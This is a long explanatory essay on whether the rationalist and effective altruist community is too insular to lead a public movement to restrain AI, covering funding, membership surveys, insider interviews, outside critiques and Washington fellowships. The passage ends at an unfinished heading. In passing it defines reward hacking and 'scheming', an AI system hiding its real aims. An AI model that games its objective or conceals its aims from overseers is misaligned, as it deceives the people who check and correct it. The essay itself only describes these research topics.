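# Is the rationalist and effective altruist community too insular to lead a public AI movement?

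## The community, the charge against it and what leading a movement means

The rationalist community and effective altruism are overlapping movements whose members did much of the early work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), when few others took an interest. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well, and the writings of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists (EAs) use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways to do the most good, and give money or choose careers accordingly. People from both movements built up AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The field has since grown beyond the two movements, and public unease about AI extends far beyond the field. Since 2023, insiders and outsiders have disputed whether the rationalists and EAs who work on AI risk or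 fund that work (together, "the community") are too insular to lead a public movement to restrain AI.

### Where the two movements came from

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed the arrival of superhuman AI. According to MIRI, he changed his mind over the next three years, concluding that somebody would have to work out how to make such a system share human values. Researchers now call that problem alignment, and MIRI turned most of its research to it. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote some 700 blog posts on reasoning, the Sequences, and in 2009 he opened LessWrong to people who had liked them. The moderators explain in the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that they review every newcomer's first post, that users expect one another to know ideas from the Sequences, and that newcomers who write about AI face particularly high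 standards. A footnote adds that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for founding the site was to help people think about AI.

Effective altruism began with charity for the world's poor. In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It had 64 members after a year. The movement's name dates from 2011, when 17 people voted on what to call a new umbrella charity, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, respondents could pick several causes. Global poverty was supported by 71%, and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The same year the philosopher Nick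 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which drew many effective altruists to AI. By 2022 about 34% of the movement's funding went to existential risk and to longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority.

The two movements were in contact long before that. Staff from MIRI, Giving What We Can and the charity evaluator GiveWell all attended the first EA Summit in 2013, where one of the main speakers was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a leading donor to AI safety. The EA movement was small. One estimate from 2019 put the number of highly engaged EAs at about 2,300, and the total at between 4,700 and 10,000. Many EAs thought AI could do great good or destroy humanity, and later took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that build the most advanced AI, to work on safety (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *How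 ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

The field has since become more technical. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counts events in the field's history. Work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of them in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rises to about 60%. Anthropic is the best-connected organisation. MIRI's kind of philosophical research is therefore no longer central, though the count doesn't show whether the people in the field changed too.

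### Who pays

Money is the community's strongest tie to AI safety. The largest source is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work through Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015. A year later its co-founder Holden Karnofsky used *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to announce "a larger 'bet'" on AI risk than on its other causes.

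In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. The estimate leaves out spending by governments and companies. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that organisations Good Ventures supported often got 80% of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation".

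The funding platform Manifund gives newer figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund attributes $409 million of 2025 giving to Coefficient, about 72% of the total for all the funders listed, and expects $1 billion from Coefficient in 2026, about 54% of the total. Both percentages are rough because some money passed from one funder to another and is listed twice, and because the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it reported that these donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025. If they also provided about a fifth of its AI funding, which is a guess, Good Ventures would have supplied a little under 60% of the listed money in 2025, close to Todd's estimate.

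The share is falling, but some of the newer funding channels involve the same people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which for years distributed Tallinn's money, recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round, and Moskovitz provided $29 million of it. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, are among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, with an expected $250 million in 2026, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

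No single funder controls the community's money. By the time Todd wrote, Good Ventures, the field's biggest donor, had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and much of the rationalist side of the community, including LessWrong and MIRI. As a foundation, it also could not contribute to political campaigns. It could therefore fund research on a large scale, but other donors would have to fund some of what a political movement needs.

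### Why the community kept away from the public

Until 2023 most of this money and effort went into research and into private contact with influential people. An insider's review, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, lists three audiences: machine-learning researchers, US policymakers (reached by "behind-the-scenes elbow-rubbing") and interested people on the internet.

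One reason was fear of starting a race. A government or company that came to believe superhuman AI was within reach might hurry to build it first. The fear had some basis. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer, recounts that Bostrom's book took the subject from rationalist blogs to the bestseller list and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The article describes a less flattering reason too, a belief that a small group of very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world without asking anyone.

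Insiders offered explanations in 2023, after a LessWrong user asked why nobody had prepared a public campaign. The replies in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* are recollections, made in hindsight by people who chose to answer, so they are better evidence of what the reasons were than of how much each one mattered. Commenters recalled that the field had been tiny, and one doubted that it made sense for computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to people to leave their research and plan a media campaign. The same commenter wrote that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered vastly more to the average person than superhuman AI, and that any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. A researcher at an AI company had expected the quality of debate to fall once the subject went mainstream, and had chosen to advise decision-makers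 in private. An organiser of volunteers thought the community had few doers compared with thinkers, and that the thinkers had very little faith in the wider public conversation and sometimes discouraged the doers from trying.

The user who started the thread suspected instead that many insiders had expected AI to become superhuman so abruptly that public opinion would not matter. One commenter replied that this may have contributed but was not the main cause. LessWrong's norms may also have played a part. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, another commenter on the forum argued that these norms oblige people to state the truth even when doing so has bad social consequences, while politics requires going along with some omissions.

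OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 upset these calculations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That month PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma had just founded in the Netherlands, held its first protest, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. MIRI shifted much of its effort to addressing a broad audience.

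One commenter in the LessWrong thread disagreed that the moment had caught the community unprepared. Newspapers were sympathetic, respected scientists had signed statements and the British government was funding safety research, all within months of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. The commenter credited twenty years of groundwork by the two movements. Another commenter had switched from technical work to outreach in 2022, partly because well-connected guests at "a rich person's party" had begun to sound worried about AI. The switch showed good foresight, but it was prompted by the same private contact with powerful people that critics complain about.

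The quiet approach also produced results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) lists among them President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Advocates of a mass movement can fairly say that no large constituency was ready to defend either measure, though it is unclear whether one would have saved them.

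### Four charges in one word

"Insular" can mean at least four different things, and people often quote evidence for one as if it settled the others.

The plainest form of insularity is narrow membership, which means having too few kinds of people, whether by sex, race, class, politics, profession or country. Surveys can test for this if they reach beyond the keenest members and researchers compare the results with a suitable group. A community that is far more male than the public may be no more male than computer science. Even a solid finding of narrowness wouldn't establish what harm it does. To show harm, a critic would need examples of concerns that the community overlooked, or of people who came, felt out of place and left.

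Closed ways of reasoning and talking are harder to measure. Jargon and a reading list are weak evidence of them, since medicine has both. LessWrong's moderators favour newcomers who address the existing arguments on a topic, which might keep out ignorance or dissent. They also insist that anyone may question positions commonly held there. Better evidence would be whether insiders answered outsiders' arguments, changed their minds because of them or funded critics. The accuracy of the community's forecasts would also help, because a group that shuts out correction should be wrong more often than its rivals.

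The charge of cult-like conduct concerns how people treat one another: leaders whom nobody may contradict, pressure to drop old friends and family, severe consequences for leaving, and protection for abusers. Former members' testimony and court records are directly relevant, but both tend to come from the worst cases. It therefore also matters how common the conduct is, and whether the community's institutions encouraged it, ignored it or expelled the people responsible.

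The last charge combines two, hidden influence and conflicts of interest, and the concentration of funding proves neither. A dominant donor may publish every grant. Coefficient keeps a public database, but Manifund found gaps in it, including a $160 million grant that Coefficient had announced in July 2026. The grant was public, but a researcher who relied on the database would have missed it. On conflicts of interest, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and give the shares to a malaria charity. Another funder, the Astralis Foundation, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Such rules suggest that funders take the danger seriously, but the rules do not cover looser ties, such as friendships and the hope of a future job, and evidence about those is much harder to find. The strongest evidence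 for this charge would be a decision that somebody made differently because of such a tie.

### Four jobs, and who is arguing

"Leading" a movement likewise involves several jobs. One is supplying ideas about what the danger is and what to do about it. Those ideas mainly need to be right, and a small, odd group can get them right. Another job is supplying money. Donors don't need to resemble the public, but they can steer a movement towards what they like to fund or what the law lets them fund.

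Speaking in public requires trust and plain language, which a narrow membership and a private vocabulary directly undermine. Organising and deciding is the most demanding job, because whoever does it chooses the demands and tactics and decides when to accept a compromise. People who give up their weekends to a cause, or risk arrest for it, can reasonably ask who made those choices and how those people can be replaced. The organising director of PauseAI's US branch told Transformer that it welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That policy allows a broad membership but leaves much of the power with whoever writes the solutions. Conflicts of interest also matter most in this job, because organisers may have to confront the companies where their friends work.

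A group may do one of these jobs well and be a poor choice for another. For example, the community could keep supplying arguments and grants while people with no connection to it run the protests.

Most of the argument comes from five camps. Grassroots activists, such as PauseAI and the more confrontational Stop AI, already protest in the streets. AI ethics scholars, among them Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, criticise the community's ideology as well as its conduct. Accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most regulation. By September 2026, several US officials opposed to regulation had also attacked effective altruism by name. A fourth camp, inside AI safety, wants a broad coalition of groups with different reasons for restraining AI, such as unions, artists and parents. It includes John Sherman, a former television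 producer who heads the AI Risk Network, and Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for online video makers. The fifth camp, also inside AI safety, distrusts mass politics. It includes the policy writer Anton Leicht and Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety.

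## What surveys, interviews and insiders say

### Who belongs

The fullest figures on membership come from effective altruists' survey of themselves, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. Respondents were 68.8% male and 75% white, and their average age was 32.4. Politically, 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". Of those who named a university they had attended, almost 30% had been to one ranked in the top 25. Forlini and Nolan used the survey's results to explain why the movement makes an easy political target.

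The imbalance between men and women changed little between 2018 and 2022. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014, 67.9% in 2018 and 66.2% in 2022. People who joined recently are more likely to be women, and less likely to be white, than people who joined early. Recruitment may have improved, or women may always have joined at the same rate but left sooner than men. The survey's organisers had not yet worked out which explanation was right.

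Rationalists appear to be even more heavily male and somewhat more mixed in politics. In an unofficial 2024 census of LessWrong users, 91.6% of respondents gave their sex at birth as male and 77.9% were non-Hispanic white. More than half worked in or studied computing. About 36% called themselves liberals, 28% libertarians, 18% social democrats and 5% conservatives. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, with the American public. The readers' mean age was 37.6, compared with 50.0 for the public.

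All of these people chose to answer. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to sample from, and the organisers suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond. The LessWrong census is weaker, with only 279 answers, down from 3,083 in 2016. Its organiser had hoped for more than a thousand and partly blamed a busy December. Neither survey separates out people who work on AI risk, since effective altruists also include people who give to malaria charities or campaign for farm animals. Those who work on AI risk could be more or less varied than the wider group surveyed.

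Even so, only an enormous sampling error could explain the gap between 4.5% on the right and the public's share. To get laws passed, a movement needs votes from more than one party, so having so few people on the right is probably a bigger handicap than the average age.

### How the community reasons

Some people in AI safety criticize their own field as insular. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each of them what big mistakes the field had made. Eight raised insularity. The only more common complaint, raised by nine, was that the field relied too much on long theoretical arguments with too little evidence behind them.

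The eight differed in what they meant. Two thought colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias and unfair treatment. Others wanted more contact with universities, or objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Gillian Hadfield gave an example of how narrowness might damage the research itself. She argued that many safety researchers treat "human values" as a list everyone could agree on, whereas social scientists would tell them that norms arise from how people deal with one another and keep changing. If she is right, some researchers have been working from a mistaken idea of what they are trying to teach machines.

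Four respondents also thought that people in the field deferred too readily to a few leaders, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Ajeya Cotra criticised researchers, including some at MIRI, for keeping results secret because they feared helping AI developers. Such secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the research.

Eight out of 17 should not be read as a rate for the whole field, because McLean picked people for their seniority, for their variety of opinion and background, and because he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticisms of it. But he counted only people who brought a complaint up, so others may have shared it. The interviews are also some evidence against the charge of insularity, since Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said the community's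 record had quite possibly been harmful for the world, and FAR.AI published the remark.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, suggest how shared assumptions could survive in a field with such critics. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that these sustain a single community with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They sketch a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums, at each step meeting people who also took the previous one.

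The description is plausible, but it would fit many professions, including medicine. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so their work offers little basis for judging whether AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Ethics specialists were nearly as inward-looking as safety specialists, doing 68.2% of their collaborating with one another, compared with 73.5% for safety specialists.

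The divide looks milder in the rest of Roytburg and Miller's results. About 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five links, against 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. They also stress that the two fields depend on a handful of go-betweens, because the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence seems to come from the ordinary structure of research networks, in which a few people have many co-authors.

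The study also covers rationalists and effective altruists only indirectly. It sorts researchers by the words in their papers, and a researcher who has never visited LessWrong can still write about "reward hacking" (when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task). It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the most inward-looking researchers are most likely to publish, so it may understate how isolated they are.

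A newer study suggests that technical training may explain part of the gap. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human subjects. About 71% of survey respondents worked in universities, so these habits extend well beyond the community's own institutions. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so their sample probably leaves out people in each field who have no interest in the other.

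### Research outside the universities

Much of the community's research never goes through a journal or conference. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the reporter Celia Ford describes a separate system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's own institutions. The usual justification is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. In 2023, researchers outside universities had given other reasons to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. They told him that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, that they were too busy, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

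The last of these is close to a definition of insularity. Membership of the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, works in a similar way. Authors must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. One researcher hiring for a new team told Ford that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

Ford also reports problems this may cause. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers warned that work on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, might repeat the errors of researchers who tried to teach language to apes fifty years ago. They worried that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

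These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how often the research is wrong. Nobody in Ford's article compares the reliability of forum research with that of conference papers. Conferences have problems too. One leading conference has had to condemn reviewers who hand their work to ChatGPT, and even Ford credits LessWrong with detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the community's largest donor. Its funding of criticism of the community counts somewhat against the idea that the community shuts critics out, but it also leaves the critics dependent on the people they criticise.

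The community is less cut off from universities than it used to be. Krueger says academics long regarded AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A larger intake should in time reduce the influence of the small founding group, unless the founders' friends select all the entrants.

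It is less clear that outside checking has improved. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie concludes that such checking cannot be common. However, one person did all the coding, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. More importantly, a paper that announces a new result usually appears before anyone has had time to repeat the work. A better test would follow papers for a few years to see whether anyone tried to repeat the work, and would do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers as a comparison.

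### Whether to part company with effective altruism

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 gave people in AI safety a practical reason to want some distance from effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues recount that the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported EA and longtermist causes through the Future Fund, whose grants had strengthened these communities and widened their influence on how outsiders thought about AI. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, and people interested only in AI risk became associated with a financial scandal in which they had played no part.

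Some readers of the 2024 survey thought the scandals had driven people out. The share of respondents on the left had fallen since 2022, and one reader suggested that leftists had quit. The organisers checked by following individuals from one survey to the next. Of the 2022 leftists they could still trace, about 27% had moved to the centre left. Leftists were roughly as likely to drop out of the data (77%) as people on the centre left (73%) or in the centre (74%). The rate was higher on the right and centre right, at around 85%, but that group started with only 79 people. People can drop out of a survey without leaving the movement, but these figures show no sign of a leftist exodus. They weakly suggest that the movement has been losing its few conservatives faster than anyone else.

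By September 2026 the effective altruist name had also become a political liability. The US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Forlini and Nolan interpret this as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit a much broader unease about AI before it leads to legislation. Their interpretation supports the case for an independent movement, because a parents' group or trade union that really is independent is harder to dismiss as a front for an odd philosophy.

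That condition is difficult to meet. Ford observes in Transformer that effective altruists are only a small part of the work on global health or animal welfare but dominate AI safety, where their donors pay for much of the training as well as the research. An organisation that dropped the label but kept the money, staff and career advice would be separate in name only, and it would look as if it had something to hide if a journalist traced the grants. Admitting the connection seems safer than disguising it, at least until other donors can provide more of the funding.

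The attacks may also matter less than they appear to. After they began, a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini and Nolan thought hostility to AI had, if anything, grown. Officials who blamed effective altruists for the public's worries had evidently not dispelled them. But the poll question was only about the danger, and people can share a worry without wanting the group most associated with it to speak for them.

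### Friends at the AI companies

For activists who want to stop or slow AI development, the community's ties to AI companies are a more serious problem than its name. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that the three companies exist. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared this to climate campaigners founding the three biggest oil companies. Three respondents said the community was too cosy with the companies. Researchers who work there may want their employer to win the AI race, and their contracts can limit what they say about the company, sometimes for life.

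Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who was also among the 17, went further than most in suspecting that the community's insularity was deliberate. She suspected that rationalists wanted to work with people who saw things as they did and to keep "dumb" people out. She recalled insiders complaining that too many irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field had become less fun. She also thought many of them unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. By her account, when MIRI turned to safety, it kept its goal of building superhuman AI but put making it safe first.

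Elmore has worked alongside these people, so her recollections deserve some weight, but they are mostly claims about other people's motives, and other explanations fit the same behaviour. Jamie Bernardi, another respondent, attributed the neglect of policy to rationalists' general mistrust of governments and their doubt that countries could coordinate. The difference matters for a public movement because people who doubted that politics could work may change their minds now that AI has become a political issue, while people who never wanted outsiders involved probably won't.

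Ford reports in Transformer that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at one of the leading AI companies or in their own office. METR, a nonprofit that tests the companies' models for dangerous abilities, has a founder and several researchers who came from those companies. Ford's sources said people generally handled these tensions in good faith, though she points out that the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

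Neither Ford nor McLean describes anyone softening a finding or dropping a demand to protect a friend. The closest example comes from an anonymous former OpenAI employee, who told Ford that lawyers and communications staff combed through research for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. An employer's control over its staff would produce that effect even if none of them had heard of effective altruism. The testimony is a good reason for a movement not to rely on company employees as spokespeople, but it is little evidence about people who merely know them.

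There is a respectable argument for staying close to the AI companies. Filan, though uneasy about their founding, told McLean that a movement needs some people to persuade from the inside and others to apply pressure from the outside, and that it is hard to tell which works better. He thought AI safety had mostly tried persuasion, while environmentalists had mostly protested against oil companies. Bernardi believed that OpenAI might have done good on balance, because ChatGPT showed the world what was coming and prompted governments to act.

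Several insiders also distrusted the activists' message. Three of the 17 thought campaigning for a pause was a bad idea, and one favoured it. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force researchers to test their methods on weak models, push development into places with looser rules and make progress more abrupt once it ended. Four thought some advocates sounded too extreme. They considered Yudkowsky too certain of disaster, and worried that PauseAI would put people off if it leaned further into protest. Evan Hubinger criticised the AI safety company Conjecture for opposing sensible measures because they did not go far enough. His example was responsible scaling policies, which are AI companies' own rules for when to add safeguards. He may well be right, but he works at Anthropic, which has such a policy, so campaigners have reason to seek a second opinion.

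Krueger took the opposite view from the four. He thought the community was too afraid of dramatic language such as "AI might take over", which gets attention and states the concern clearly. These interviews date from 2023 and early 2024, and some speakers may have changed their minds since. But at the time, a campaign for a pause could not have counted on the experts in its own field to support its main demand.

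## What outside critics, reporters and criminal cases show

Insiders mostly complain about habits the community could change, while outside critics go further and criticize its founding ideas, its methods in Washington or, in a few cases, its part in violence.

### The argument from eugenics

The best-known academic attack comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they criticised seven movements and beliefs that they call the TESCREAL bundle. The T is for transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want new kinds of minds to spread through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. The remaining letters are for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The pair coined the acronym while Torres was curating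 a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inherently unsafe. They argue that engineers can test a tool with a defined job, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do almost anything. To explain why companies pursue AGI anyway, they draw on the writings of the field's leaders, reporting on who funds whom and histories of eugenics. The first eugenicists, from Francis Galton onwards, tried to control who had children. A second wave arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists also developed transhumanism, to which Gebru and Torres connect the rest of the bundle.

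They argue that the seven still have four things in common: this history and many of the same members, a belief that the future holds either utopia or doom, discriminatory attitudes with a fixation on IQ, and great influence backed by billionaires. In their view, these ideas drive the race for AGI, even though many people working on it don't hold them. They say the harm is already happening, because companies use up vast resources, release systems that nobody can properly test, and escape blame by presenting themselves as guardians of humanity's safety.

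Some of this criticism is well founded. The memberships do overlap, and most of the seven labels would fit Yudkowsky or Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. The complaint about companies that use safety as a shield doesn't depend on eugenics, but it applies much better to people who build AGI than to people who want to stop it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, cites Torres's answer that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

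Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label explains something to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI is among the most important technologies and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share a belief in elections and free speech that a medieval peasant would see as the main thing about them. People who share premises can still disagree about every practical decision, and they can also accept one idea without the others. Brennan says effective altruists commonly worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

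Torres also fears that people who value trillions of future lives will sacrifice people alive today. Brennan replies that the evidence for this is mostly thought experiments, which moral philosophers of every school produce, and that large EA funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions, and that the danger comes from this. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres, one of the community's fiercest critics, is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the main demand of a movement to restrain AI.

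Other objections come from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, contested the acronym in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* and in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that contrasted "bourgeois futurism" with possible alternatives. The existence of left-wing futurists is some evidence that transhumanism doesn't commit anyone to the politics of Silicon Valley billionaires.

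Shared intellectual ancestry, then, shows very little about who is fit to lead. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the critics' own language to theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. That history shouldn't discredit Gebru and Torres, for the same reason that Galton doesn't discredit a safety researcher born a century later.

A disability-rights group could reasonably refuse to follow leaders who rank people by IQ, whatever the origin of the habit. As evidence of present attitudes, Gebru and Torres cite offensive statements by prominent figures and examples of support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Such quotations are a liability for anyone who wants to speak for the public, though they can't show how many members agree.

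### Doubting the estimates but not the framework

Venkatesh Rao has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years, has friends among them and considers their stated aims mostly good. In *EA Safety* (2026), he writes that they are skilled at expressing doubt within a model but poor at doubting the model itself. A forecaster may lower a probability from 80% to 60% and look modest without ever questioning what counts as valuable, which evidence is admissible or who has the right to set priorities. Doubting the model itself might require admitting that people from another culture or moral tradition understand something the model cannot represent.

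A good reply is that many rationalists and effective altruists evidently don't trust their framework without limit. Brennan describes a running debate among them about when to "get off the crazy train", meaning when to reject a conclusion even though the argument for it seems valid. Many stop at different points and cannot give a principled reason. Rao's portrait also relies on long acquaintance and doesn't compare the community with economists or climate scientists, who might share the fault.

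Even so, his point is more relevant to leadership than the TESCREAL argument is. It fits Gillian Hadfield's complaint that safety researchers treat human values as a list. A coalition also includes people whose reasons can't be reduced to a common measure. For example, an illustrator may object to AI as theft, and a parent may object to a chatbot that befriends children. Both will probably notice that an organiser who ranks their concerns by expected deaths tends to treat them as useful allies with minor problems.

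### Paid advisers in Washington

Reporters have looked for influence rather than attitudes. In October 2023 *Politico* revealed that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed that the three senators leading the work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans for licensing AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

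Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that talk of distant risks would divert Congress from rules that would immediately restrict companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that only a few large firms could cope with a licensing regime, and that these were the firms in Open Philanthropy's network. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, reports her remarks and Open Philanthropy's response. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it was separate from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that ran the fellowship, and had no say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He acknowledged that Horizon had begun the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

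Lazzaro described the influence as covert, but Open Philanthropy disclosed the funding. It had listed the names and placements of 15 fellows on its website, and the scheme carried the foundation's name. Open Philanthropy (2022) gives the sum for that year's group as $2,869,940. The arrangement was also legal, under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries. Still, a web page does little to inform visitors to a senator's office, who may have had no idea who was paying the adviser they met.

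Two years later, the programme had grown, but a reporter still found little evidence of its effects. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

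Nobody in these reports identifies a clause that a fellow wrote to please a donor, but a funder doesn't need to give orders if the people who apply already share its concerns. The sums were also small compared with the nearly $69 million that five technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022, although a fellow working inside an office has better access than a lobbyist. These fellowships are a reasonable way to get expertise into government, but they are poor preparation for leading a public movement because everyone involved answers to a senator or a foundation rather than to the public.

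### Was the call for a slowdown coordinated?

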